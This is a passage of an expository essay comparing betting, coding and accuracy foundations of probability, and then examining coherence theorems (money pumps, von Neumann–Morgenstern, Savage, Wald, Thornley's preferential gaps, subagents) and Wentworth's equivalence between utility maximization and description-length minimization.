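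A code length of ℓ corresponds to staking 2^−ℓ of one's capital, so Kraft's inequality means that the stakes cannot total more than one's capital. The impossible lengths 1, 1 and 2 would require staking 125% of it. The wasteful lengths 2, 2 and 2 correspond to staking a quarter on each horse and throwing away the remaining quarter.

### Where the match fails

A person risks a Dutch book when they offer prices to others. In Kelly's race the bookmaker sets the prices, so he bears that risk, and the gambler only divides her money among the horses. If he offered four-for-one on each of three horses, his prices would be £0.25 each and sum to £0.75, and anyone could stake a third of their money on each horse and be certain to gain a third. The gambler's shares of her money add up to 1 whatever she believes, because she can't spend more than she has.

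The racegoer with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 would need 110% of his money to stake in proportion to them. If he scales his stakes down to fit, he bets 0.455, 0.273 and 0.273, as a coherent person might. His incoherence can't be seen in these bets, although it cost him ten pence when he treated his credences as prices. Similarly, no code can have a Kraft sum of 1.1, whereas people can hold credences that sum to 1.1, even though doing so seems to be a mistake. An impossibility is a firmer constraint than a loss, because people can choose to accept a loss, but it can't explain what is wrong with something they actually do.

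The match also needs a bookmaker who takes no cut. If the bookmaker pays 2.7-for-one on every horse, the gambler following Kelly's formulas stakes about 21% of her capital on Archer, keeps the rest and ignores the other two horses. Her capital still grows, at 0.050 doublings per race, but we could not infer her credences from her stakes. Kelly acknowledged that a cut makes the link with information less direct.

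Even without a cut, the gambler needs a reason to maximize growth. Putting everything on Archer would give her more expected capital after ten races, but she would have a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being broke. Kelly proved that if the betting never stops, a gambler who maximizes growth will almost certainly get ahead of anyone who bets different fixed shares, and stay ahead. He conceded that with a set number of bets, the choice depends on how she values a fortune compared with ruin. He also imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet a dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return.

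The economist Paul Samuelson long objected that Kelly's rule suits only people whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. Arcos and colleagues answer with a family of strategies for different attitudes to risk. Under one cautious strategy, the gambler would stake 0.414, 0.293 and 0.293, which lies between her probabilities and the bookmaker's equal odds. Two people with the same credences can therefore stake differently without either making a mistake.

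Restrictions on betting also break the link between information and growth rate. *The Kid, the Clerk, and the Gambler* (Madsen 2015) gives an example in which a gambler may bet any part of her money on a single guess at a code of four binary digits, and a correct guess pays sixteen-for-one. An informant reveals the digits to her one at a time. Each digit carries 1 bit of information, but successive digits raise her growth rate by 0.04, 0.22, 0.79 and 2.95 bits. Both totals are 4 bits, but the early digits add little because she can back only one guess.

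### A score that is also a code length

The logarithmic score connects the coding argument with the accuracy argument. It gives a forecaster a penalty of −log₂ of the probability she assigned to the actual outcome, which is also the length of the ideal codeword for that outcome. With three or more outcomes, it is the only smooth proper score, up to rescaling and adding a constant, that depends only on this probability. Message length has the same property because the sender transmits only the codeword for the actual outcome.

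By itself this score doesn't discourage incoherence. Someone with credence 1 in every horse would pay nothing whichever won. A clerk couldn't copy her, since three codewords of length zero have a Kraft sum of 3. The accuracy argument prevents the trick in another way, by scoring every proposition, including the false ones, for which a credence of *q* costs −log₂ (1 − q). Here are the total costs in bits for the spectator with credences of 1/4 in Bishop, 1/4 in Comet and 2/5 in "Bishop or Comet", and for the nearest coherent credences:

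| Credences | Cost if Archer wins | Cost if Bishop or Comet wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4 and 2/5 | 1.567 | 3.737 |
| 0.220, 0.220 and 0.440 | 1.555 | 3.725 |

Her loss is about 0.012 bits higher than it needs to be in every case. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* reports a general proof by Predd and colleagues that an incoherent forecast always has a higher loss than the nearest coherent one, by at least the distance between them. For the logarithmic score, that distance is a sum of KL divergences, one for each proposition.

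The table can be read as a comparison of telegram lengths. Suppose a spectator must tell one bookmaker whether Bishop won, a second whether Comet won, and a third whether either horse won. She uses her credences to make a separate code for each bookmaker. None of these codes is wasteful on its own, so Kraft's inequality alone doesn't reveal a problem with her credences. But coherent codes make the three messages shorter in total, whichever horse wins. Over a batch of 1,000 races they save about 12 digits, and rounding to whole digits adds back at most three.

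Coding can supply a dominance argument for additivity, but the argument requires more than decodability. It requires one person who cares about the total length of several messages, much as a Dutch book requires someone for whom bets that are fair separately are also fair together. It also requires a reason for her code lengths to follow her credences, just as the betting argument requires a reason for her prices to follow them. The coding argument has an advantage because message lengths add up, whereas the values of sums of money may not.

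### Probability from bets without credences

In *Probability and Finance* (2001), Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk built a theory of probability on betting, without involving anyone's degrees of belief. They followed work that Jean Ville published in 1939. In their theory, a forecaster announces prices, a sceptic bets at those prices without risking debt, and then an outcome occurs. The prices may come from a physical theory, a weather service or a market.

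An event's upper probability is the smallest starting capital that guarantees the sceptic at least £1 if the event happens. If the forecaster sells tickets on all three horses at £0.50, £0.25 and £0.25, the sceptic needs £0.50 to cover "Bishop or Comet", so its probability is 1/2. If the forecaster trades only in Archer, at £0.50, the sceptic's cheapest way to have £1 when Bishop wins is a £0.50 bet against Archer. Bishop's upper probability is then 1/2, and his lower probability is zero. The theory therefore allows imprecise beliefs, which the Dutch book argument rules out by assumption.

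Over a long series, the sceptic's winnings measure how badly the prices fit the results. Suppose the forecaster gives Archer even odds in each of 100 races, and Archer wins 80. With hindsight, the sceptic would have staked 80% of her capital on Archer and 20% against him in every race, which would have multiplied her capital by about 235 million. Without hindsight, she could still have multiplied it by about 23 million, whatever the order of the wins, by staking a share of (wins so far + 1) / (races so far + 2) on Archer in each race and the rest against him.

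These are also coding results. The even-odds code takes 100 digits for the record, and the best code in hindsight takes 72.2. The sceptic's rule corresponds to a code that mixes all possible win rates evenly and takes 75.5 digits. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) traces strategies of this kind to Krichevsky and Trofimov's work on universal codes. A gambler who uses their mixture falls short of the best possible growth by an amount that increases only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

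Shafer and Vovk connect prices with the world through one assumption, that no strategy chosen in advance will multiply the sceptic's capital by a very large factor. They derive the law of large numbers and other classical theorems from this assumption. Their approach makes betting a foundation for statistical claims as well as for personal belief, which weakens the complaint that betting interpretations apply only to gamblers. But they require from the start that the forecaster's prices allow no sure gain, so they don't show why a person's credences should be additive.

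### Assumptions about value

Wentworth's claim in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* that information-theoretic interpretations of probability are the more solid ones looks weakest when we try to derive the axioms. The usual formulas for entropy and divergence presuppose a distribution. Kraft's inequality doesn't, but *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game* (2008) points out that the numbers it gives may sum to less than 1, and each applies only to a single message. The Dutch book argument covers compound events directly, because a ticket on Bishop and a ticket on Comet together are a ticket on "Bishop or Comet".

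The coherence argument, however, requires an assumption about value. De Finetti needed utilities to obtain probabilities, while von Neumann and Morgenstern needed probabilities to obtain utilities. This seemed circular to a commenter on *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, who suggested, half in jest, that the two results at least show the concepts to be equivalent in some sense. The coding argument avoids this circularity because counting digits doesn't require a theory of value.

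That is an advantage, but coding still depends on desires. Kraft's inequality holds whatever anyone wants, but to reject a wasteful code, someone must want shorter messages, and to reject the spectator's three codes, she must want a shorter total. Kelly claimed that his gambler's rule followed from the way repeated bets multiply and had nothing to do with the value she attached to money, but his remarks about a limited number of bets show that her values matter in that case. The monk who wants nothing has no more reason to save digits than to save pounds. Wentworth's theorem about minimal maps applies without an agent, but it starts from a probability distribution, so it can't give the monk a reason to have one.

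The accuracy argument suits the monk best if he cares about truth. It belongs partly to both sides, because its theorem has the form of a coherence theorem and, with the logarithmic score, its loss is measured in bits.

### Hidden variables, evidence and priors

The betting argument has trouble with facts that nobody will ever bet on, because unsettled bets on "A or B" support only half of additivity, as *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* explains. Coding might therefore seem better suited to such facts. In *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event*, Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2014) conclude that rational degrees of belief must be probabilities but that some probabilities don't represent uncertainty relevant to any decision.

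A clerk can't send a message about something he never finds out, so codes can account for hidden facts only through their effects on what people observe. If one of two horses in a race is lame and nobody ever learns which, the best code still gives weight to both hypotheses, because lameness affects who wins. A bookmaker's prices could reflect the same weights. But if a hidden fact affects no message, the weights don't change the code, and if it affects no payout, they don't change the prices. The accuracy argument covers even these facts, as long as claims about them are either true or false.

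Each side has a partial argument for updating by conditionalization. Lewis's Dutch book guarantees a loss, but only to someone with a known plan to depart from conditionalization. In coding terms, such a plan amounts to switching codes partway through, which does worse only on average. If the spectator who plans to give all of Comet's share to Bishop bet this way at Kelly's races, his capital would grow by 0.024 doublings per race instead of 0.085. Neither argument shows a fault in someone who changed her mind without having planned to.

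Information theory offers reasons for choosing a particular prior, which the Dutch book argument does not. The Dutch book argument permits any coherent prior, even one that gives Comet a credence of 0.99 for no reason. Coding theory recommends particular priors, such as the mixture with the smallest worst-case excess code length, or the weights that Solomonoff derived from program lengths. It also measures the effect of starting without an opinion. The sceptic who had no initial opinion about Archer's win rate needed only 3.3 digits more than the best code in hindsight. Each recommendation depends on a further standard, such as guarding against the worst case or choosing a particular computer, and someone who rejects that standard can reject the prior without inconsistency.

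### Reasoners who don't know all of mathematics

Both foundations in their classical forms require too much logical knowledge. If someone has credence 0.9 in Fermat's Last Theorem, a bookmaker can exploit her, and a code based on her credence is longer than necessary because it reserves a codeword for "false". But only someone who knows that the theorem is true can tell that her bets or her code are wasteful. Kolmogorov complexity requires even more logical knowledge, because it is the length of the shortest program, however long that program takes to run. The decimal digits of π have low complexity because a short program generates them, but a compressor that hasn't found such a program will store them at about 3.32 bits each.

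The most developed answer is based on betting. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that publishes daily prices for tickets on mathematical sentences. Each ticket pays $1 if its sentence is true. Meanwhile, a theorem prover gradually reports which sentences it has proved. Traders, which are computer programs that run in reasonable (polynomial) time, can buy or sell tickets at the published prices.

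A trader exploits the market if its possible wealth grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. "Possible" here means consistent with what the theorem prover has reported so far, so consequences that nobody has worked out don't count in a trader's favor. The algorithm simulates the traders, gives them budgets, combines their orders and looks for prices at which the combined order can gain almost nothing in any possible case. Such prices always exist because the traders' orders must vary continuously with prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no trader of this kind can exploit the resulting market.

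Suppose the market kept a price of $0.30 on each distant digit of π being a 7. A trader could sell every such ticket, pay out on about a tenth of them if the digits continue as they have so far, and make unlimited money. The prices must therefore settle near $0.10, unless some fast program can find a better pattern. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the market eventually prices them near $1 before anyone has proved them. In the limit, the prices form a coherent probability distribution that gives every string of data at least a fixed fraction of the weight it has under Solomonoff's universal prior.

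The guarantee is weaker than the Dutch book theorem's because the prices may be incoherent on any given day, and a trader may make some money from them. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. But the guarantee replaces the rule that nobody may ever take a sure profit from you with the rule that no limited reasoner may take unlimited profits, a standard that a limited reasoner can meet.

### Three norms to justify

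Betting and accuracy arguments support the norm that credences should be probabilities better than coding arguments do. The betting argument requires definite prices and bets whose values add up, while the accuracy argument requires a suitable score. A coding argument can match them only by taking the same form, in which someone wants to minimize the total length of several messages. Wentworth's description of the coding foundation as "much more solid" is hard to defend for this norm, because the coding argument that establishes additivity is the accuracy theorem with inaccuracy measured in digits.

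The information-theoretic foundation has a better case when it comes to saying what a probability of 1/4 means, or which probabilities to start with. A code length is a definite quantity even where nobody has stated a betting price, and coding theory gives reasons for choosing among coherent priors. The two foundations are closer on conditionalization. The betting argument raises the more serious objection to a bad updating plan, but the coding argument better explains what is wrong with it.

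Neither foundation justifies maximizing expected utility. A spectator who always picks the option with the best worst case would pay nothing for a ticket that might lose, so nobody can make a Dutch book against her, and her codes can still be perfect. Kelly's gambler maximizes the expected logarithm of her capital, but only because she wants her money to grow over an endless series of races. She would need another reason to maximize it for a single race, or for anything she can't reinvest.

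## What do coherence theorems show about agents with goals?

Dutch book arguments test a person's credences but don't limit how cautiously she chooses. An argument about goals has to start from her preferences, and the simplest one doesn't use probabilities.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose she has a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple. She then trades the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom, both at no charge. She now has the slice she started with and a penny less. A series of trades like this, where each trade is acceptable by her own preferences but she loses money overall, is called a money pump.

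### From cycles to rankings

A diner who knew about all three offers in advance would see that taking the onion leads back to mushroom, so she would stop at pineapple. But the cook can still exploit her by asking for his penny first. He offers her onion now for a penny. If she declines, he will offer pineapple for free, and if she declines that too, he will let her choose between mushroom and onion, also for free. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would choose mushroom over onion at the last step, so at the step before she would take the pineapple to avoid the mushroom. So she is now choosing between onion for a penny and free pineapple. She prefers onion, so she pays a penny for a slice she could have had for free at the last step.

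A diner with no such cycle can rank the toppings. There must be at least one topping that she prefers no other topping to. Otherwise she could keep moving to one she preferred, and with finitely many toppings she would eventually return to one she had left, completing a cycle. She ranks that topping first and repeats the process with the rest. Numbering the places from the bottom gives scores that agree with all her preferences. Three toppings can be ranked in six ways without ties, and the money pump argument gives no reason to choose one ranking over another.

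These scores express only an order. To get amounts, Yudkowsky considers Alice, who has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She bought oranges at four apples each and sold them for two and three, so she ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. Whatever the fruits are worth to her, she has lost three apples and gained nothing. To rule out losses like this, her trades must fit a consistent exchange rate, and exchange rates between everything she wants amount to a utility function. Yudkowsky adds that large, indivisible purchases can make the rate less precise.

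### Four parts of a coherence theorem

A coherence argument has four parts: a set of choices, such as swaps of pizza or fruit; a measure of loss, such as pennies or apples; a condition that the agent's choices are not dominated; and a conclusion about structure, such as a ranking or an exchange rate. It is less clear what could measure loss for an agent with no use for pennies or apples. A theorem without the measure of loss and the dominance condition may still be true and useful, but it gives no reason to think that an agent without the structure is worse off.

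### Three theorems about risk

A ranking of pizzas doesn't tell the diner whether to take pineapple for certain or toss a coin between onion and mushroom. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers such choices between lotteries. Its four conditions, or axioms, are:

- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, she likes one at least as much as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.
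- **Independence:** if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a chance *p* of X, and otherwise Z, to the same chance of Y, and otherwise Z.
- **Continuity:** if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

Her preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Suppose she ranks onion first, pineapple second and mushroom last, and we assign onion a utility of 1 and mushroom 0. Completeness and continuity imply that she likes some gamble between onion and mushroom exactly as much as a certain pineapple. If that gamble gives a 0.7 chance of onion, pineapple has a utility of 0.7. Independence lets her replace pineapple with that gamble inside any other lottery, so she likes an even chance of pineapple or mushroom as much as a 0.35 chance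 of onion and otherwise mushroom. Every lottery over the three toppings reduces in this way to a chance of onion, and she prefers the lottery where that chance is higher.

*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) identifies independence as the axiom that makes preferences linear in probabilities. Without it, a person can still rank every lottery consistently, but she need not maximize expected utility. Many people violate it. Most prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet most prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair preceded by a coin toss, where heads means getting nothing.

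Yudkowsky builds a money pump from this pattern, which economists call the Allais paradox. A switch is set to the $1 million gamble. Before the toss, the player pays a penny to move it to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, she pays another penny to move it back. She would have won the same prize without paying anything if she had left the switch alone. But if she expects to change her mind, she can refuse to pay the first penny, so the pump works only on someone who doesn't plan ahead. Yudkowsky calls his examples "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist".

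Savage's theorem derives probabilities from preferences instead of assuming them. The preferences are between acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, such as every possible winner of a race. Savage assumes that a person's preferences over all such acts are complete and transitive, and that they satisfy several other postulates. One is that if two acts have the same outcomes whenever some event fails to happen, her preference between them doesn't depend on what those shared outcomes are. From these postulates he derives a utility function and a probability distribution for which she maximizes expected utility.

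The theorem isn't stated in terms of loss, although Savage had dominance in mind. He introduced the sure-thing principle as an informal dominance condition to motivate two of his postulates, according to Baccelli and Hartmann's *The Sure-Thing Principle*. Those postulates don't rule out every failure of dominance. De Finetti's lottery over all the whole numbers, in which each number has probability zero, shows this. One ticket pays nothing, and another pays 1/*n* units of utility if number *n* comes up. The second ticket pays more whichever number is drawn. But the chance of drawing a number up to 1,000 is zero, so the ticket's expected utility is at most 1/1,000. The same argument works for any number above 1,000, so the expected utility must be zero, and an expected utility maximizer is indifferent between the tickets.

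Countable additivity would rule out this lottery, but Savage's axioms don't include it. *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) uses the same kind of event, one with positive probability that is made up of infinitely many cells, each with probability zero. Shuo Li, who worked out the proofs with Jingni Yang, claims in *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026) that, given an extra axiom of set theory, every agent who satisfies Savage's axioms will treat some dominated act as no worse than the act that dominates it. The problem doesn't arise when there are only finitely many states, as in a horse race.

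Yudkowsky believes the real argument for expected utility is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. In the theorem, an agent observes something about an unknown state of the world and then acts. A policy specifies an action for each observation, possibly chosen at random. The theorem takes as given the utility of each action in each state and the probability of each observation in each state. One policy dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high in every state and higher in at least one. When everything is finite, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every state a positive probability.

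Suppose Archer may be fit or lame. A ticket on Archer is worth 4 units if he is fit and nothing if he is lame, a ticket on Bishop is worth the reverse, and a voucher is always worth 1. A spectator who picks the option with the best worst case takes the voucher. But tossing a coin to choose between the tickets is worth 2 on average in both states, so the voucher is dominated. If the voucher were worth 3, nothing would dominate it, and it would be the best choice for anyone whose probability that Archer is fit is between 1/4 and 3/4. Such probabilities can be read from a graph that shows each policy as a point, with its value in one state on one axis and its value in the other state on the other. The policies fill a region with straight edges. At any undominated point, a straight line can touch the region without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives the odds between the states.

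This argument against the cautious spectator assumes part of what it is meant to prove, that a gamble is worth its average payoff. The coin toss is worth 2 only on average. She may end up with a worthless ticket, and someone who cares about the worst case will not accept the average as a measure of the toss's value. Cheng and Börgers (2023) make the same assumption in a more general theory in *Dominance and Optimality*. They define dominance as higher expected utility across a variety of situations, and show that under certain assumptions every undominated choice is optimal in some situation.

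| | Choices | Measure of loss | Condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza pump | Swaps of toppings | Pennies | She never pays to go in a circle | A ranking |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Lotteries with known probabilities | None | Four axioms | Utilities |
| Savage | Acts with uncertain outcomes | None | Axioms partly motivated by dominance | Utilities and probabilities |
| Wald | Policies for acting on observations | Expected utility in each state | No policy dominates hers | Probabilities of the states |

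### The case against coherence theorems

Writers on AI safety often claim that an agent who can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy. They use this claim to predict that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem they cite supports the claim. The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems aren't about dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems are, but they constrain only credences. Wald's theorem connects dominance with expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

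Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. But a woman choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none if a dollar comes with the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. A utility function cannot represent the gap as a tie, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, though she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

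A trader might try to exploit this gap by offering her the album for her egg, then the egg minus a dollar for the album. Her preferences allow both swaps but require neither. She can protect herself by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg, she will refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album.

Thornley proves that this policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers. The policy could make her do so only if it ruled out an option B, because she had turned down a better option A, and left her with an option C that is worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and with foresight she would have taken A.

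Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments* defends all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. He holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen. If so, having given up the egg earlier cannot make it irrational for her to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. But the two swaps together are irrational. Gustafsson also holds that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice, so the first swap must be irrational. He uses the resulting rule to build a pump in which her preferences force her to lose.

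Thornley replies that her policy protects her from this pump too. A prediction about artificial agents would also have to assume that they ignore the options they have turned down, and they have a good reason not to. The dispute affects the other axioms, because Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. It doesn't affect the pizza pump, because that diner has a preference between any two toppings.

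Some readers' objection to Thornley's title, that a theorem is still a theorem when someone doubts its assumptions, is mostly about wording. Another reader, Charlie Steiner, replied that an agent following Thornley's policy will look to an observer as if it had complete preferences, because its past choices determine what it will refuse later. Thornley answered that an observer cannot identify a dominated choice without deciding what the agent's preferences are about. For example, someone who pays to swap vanilla for strawberry, then chocolate, then vanilla again loses out if she cares about flavours, but not if she cares about sequences of trades.

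In a comment on *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Wentworth wrote that most critics of coherence arguments know only the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and are right that its assumptions are too strong. He considers Wald's and Savage's theorems the central ones, and these derive an agent's probabilities instead of assuming them. He conceded that they have problems too, but not the ones critics usually raise. His reply answers the objection to starting with known probabilities, but not Thornley's objection, since both theorems assume completeness.

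### Committees and markets

Wentworth had raised the problem of completeness himself in *Why Subagents?* (2019). It describes an agent that prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and prefers a pizza with both toppings to any of these. If it has pepperoni or mushroom, it won't trade either for the other. Its preferences contain no cycle, so nobody can use it as a money pump.

The agent behaves like a committee of two in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushroom, and both must agree to any change. Wentworth argues that a committee that requires unanimity can represent any consistent preferences over finitely many options. Each member has a complete ranking, and the committee prefers B to A when B is higher in every ranking. For any two options between which the agent has no preference, it is enough to include one member who prefers the first and another who prefers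 the second.

He applies this idea to agents with internal state. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston if she has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. Her preferences look inconsistent until we treat "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as separate states. She can't move directly from one to the other, so she never has to choose between them.

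Financial markets are Wentworth's main example. A market's internal state is the distribution of wealth among its traders. After a boom, bold traders own more of the wealth, and the market as a whole holds riskier assets than it would after a crash, even at the same prices. Wentworth argued that such a market is inexploitable but has no single utility function. In economists' terms, it has no representative agent.

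He later took back part of this claim. Nate Soares, who retold their discussion in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, persuaded him that the committee's members would do better by making a contract. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell use themselves as an example, with these utilities for three pizzas:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
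| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. They refuse both swaps, so David averages 2 and John 1.5. If both drop their vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which raises David's average to 2.5 and John's to 2. Both gain because pepperoni replaces mushroom while they eat anchovy as often as before.

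If the second situation arises three times as often as the first, David loses 0.25 on average under this contract. The two men can fix this by having David drop his veto with a probability of only 1/3. Both then gain 0.25 on average. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same method works whenever an agent prefers B to A but has no preference between either of them and some C. An agent with no such gap in its preferences is already maximizing a utility function. They conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, because an agent would do better by completing them. If economists are right that real markets have no representative agent, someone should be able to earn money by arranging the missing contracts.

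The argument depends on several assumptions, some of which Wentworth and Lorell list. The two men must agree about which offers are likely, and they must ignore future offers when they trade but consider them when they sign the contract. The contract benefits them only on average. John is worse off whenever he starts with mushroom and ends up with anchovy, so the original committee is not dominated in every case.

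In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that the argument covers only one decision rule, in which the agent rejects any offer that some member ranks below what the agent has now. If a woman who follows this rule is offered the album for her egg, and then the egg plus a dollar for the album, she refuses the first swap and misses the dollar. But an agent that plans ahead can accept both swaps without completing its preferences.

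### Can any behaviour count as coherent?

Rohin Shah raised a more basic objection that does not depend on completeness. A creature that lies on the ground twitching perfectly maximizes expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to whatever it does after each possible history of the world and 0 to anything else. Richard Ngo has made a similar point, and AI Impacts (2021) notes that any history of behaviour is compatible with coherence. If every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function, learning that an agent maximizes one gives no information about what it will do.

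Money-pump arguments face the same problem. Grace (2021) illustrates it in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* with a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline could claim to have money-pumped her, but she wanted to visit Paris. Likewise, the diner might enjoy swapping slices.

Schwarz's essay *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* raises a difficulty for money-pump arguments. If outcomes include everything a person cares about, they may include how she came to choose them. The same outcome then can't appear at two points in a series of choices, though a money pump requires it to, and many lotteries over such outcomes may make no sense. Schwarz suggests testing decision rules on an agent who cares only about money. If a rule makes that agent lose money needlessly, it can't be the right rule for everyone.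 He admits this supports expected utility only indirectly, as the simplest general rule that passes the test.

Grace argues that coherence still tells us something about agents, even though any behaviour could be coherent. An observer can invent a utility function that fits the behaviour, but the agent may not have those preferences. In her example, an assistant program buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It might have wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it wants a better membership and more money, it now pays a dollar more than it did at first for fewer hours, so it has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and competition may favour programs that don't waste money.

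Grace expects such changes to make the agent's existing preferences less conflicted. For example, an agent that will give somewhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a taste for a particular sequence of trades. This is a reasonable guess about agents whose preferences exist apart from their behaviour, but coherence theorems don't show which agents have such preferences. Grace also doesn't claim that the pressure is strong, and notes that people remain incoherent about the Allais gambles. One could instead reject the twitching creature's utility function as too complicated, but that would require a measure of complexity.

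### Valuing only the final state

Wentworth and Lorell's 2024 toy coherence theorem avoids triviality by giving value only to the agent's final state, not the path it takes there. The agent moves between finitely many states in a fixed number of steps. It always knows its current state and what each action will lead to. Its policy specifies an action for every state and time.

Suppose the diner has two rounds of swaps before she eats, every topping is available in both rounds, and she cares only about the slice she eats. In each round, her policy is to swap mushroom for pineapple, pineapple for onion, and onion for mushroom. If she enters the last round with mushroom, she eats pineapple when she could have had any topping, so the policy can be optimal only if pineapple is at least as good as the other two. The same reasoning applies to onion and mushroom, so all three must be equally good.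 If she likes some toppings more than others, then for at least one starting topping she eats a worse slice than she could have had, even though no money changes hands and nobody is trying to exploit her.

For longer problems, the proof works backwards from the end. The value of a state at time *t* is the value of the best state the agent can reach in one more step:

V(s, t) = max V(s′, t + 1), over all states s′ reachable from s.

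A policy is optimal if it always moves to a reachable state with the highest value. Suppose two states both allow a move to A or to B, and the policy chooses A from one and B from the other. Then A and B must have equal value at that time, and so must the final states that the policy reaches from them. If a chain of such equalities connects all the final states, the policy can be optimal only for an agent that doesn't care which final state it reaches. If not, one can group the final states that must have equal value, rank the groups, and assign values by rank. The policy is optimal for these values, and they aren't all equal.

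The theorem has all four parts of a coherence theorem. The choices are moves between states, and the loss is the difference in value between the final state the agent reaches and the best one it could have reached. If each combination of state and time counts as a separate case, then for any assignment of unequal values to the final states, an optimal policy dominates an inconsistent one. The conclusion is that the policy's choices must fit a ranking of final states that doesn't rank them all equally.

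The theorem depends on restricting value to the final state. If earlier steps could also have value, one could reward the agent at each step for whatever it did, and every policy would be optimal. Wentworth and Lorell therefore take coherence to be about whether a system maximizes utility over specified things, such as the state of the world at a later time, rather than whether it maximizes just any utility function. The theorem doesn't show that an agent cares about such things.

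Preferential gaps remain a problem because the theorem assumes completeness by giving each final state a single number. Suppose the woman with the egg and the album chooses the egg in some situations and the album in others, even when a dollar comes with the egg. Under the theorem, her policy is optimal only if the egg, the album and the egg with a dollar all have equal value, although she always chooses the egg with a dollar over the egg alone. With any other values her policy is suboptimal, even though she has never acted against a preference.

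Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also leaves out uncertainty. They note that their proof fails if the agent isn't sure which state it is in, because its choices then can't depend on the state alone. Their theorem derives only the agent's values, and they would like one that also derives its probabilities, as Savage's does.

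## How can maximizing expected utility be the same as shortening a description?

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem derives values for an agent that always knows what its actions will lead to. Wentworth's 2021 equivalence allows for uncertainty, but it starts with a utility function instead of deriving one. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, he introduces the idea with an example from Alex Flint, in which builders turn piles of lumber into a house. Suppose a code for states of the world gives short codewords to worlds with the house and long ones to worlds with only the lumber. When the builders finish, the world has a shorter description in this code. The result is also robust, because the builders still end up with a house if somebody moves the lumber ten feet to the left.

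"Short" here means short in a chosen code, which is unrelated to Kolmogorov complexity. One commenter wanted a wall with as many pigeonholes as possible, and objected that each added hole makes the wall more complex because it increases the number of ways to arrange the holes. Wentworth replied that the code can assign even longer codewords to smooth walls.

### Turning utilities into code lengths

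Suppose the diner's utilities are 0 for mushroom, 1 for pineapple and 2 for onion. Wentworth converts them into a target distribution, which he calls M₂:

P(x | M₂) = exp(αu(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(αu(x)).

Here α can be any positive number, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. If α is the natural logarithm of 2, the exponentials are 1, 2 and 4, so the target probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The ideal code length for an outcome is then

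−log₂ P(x | M₂) = log₂ Z − (α / ln 2) u(x) = 2.807 − u(x).

Mushroom takes 2.807 bits, pineapple 1.807 and onion 0.807, so each unit of utility shortens the description by one bit.

What the diner does leads to some distribution over slices, the world distribution, which Wentworth calls M₁. Averaging the code length over it gives

expected code length = log₂ Z − (α / ln 2) × expected utility.

Since log₂ Z doesn't depend on what she does, any choice that raises her expected utility shortens the expected description, and vice versa. Conversely, if a target assigns every outcome a positive probability, the logarithm of that probability serves as a utility function. The equivalence holds regardless of how actions affect the world distribution. Wentworth notes that one can condition on the action, as evidential decision theory does, or treat it as an intervention, as causal decision theory does.

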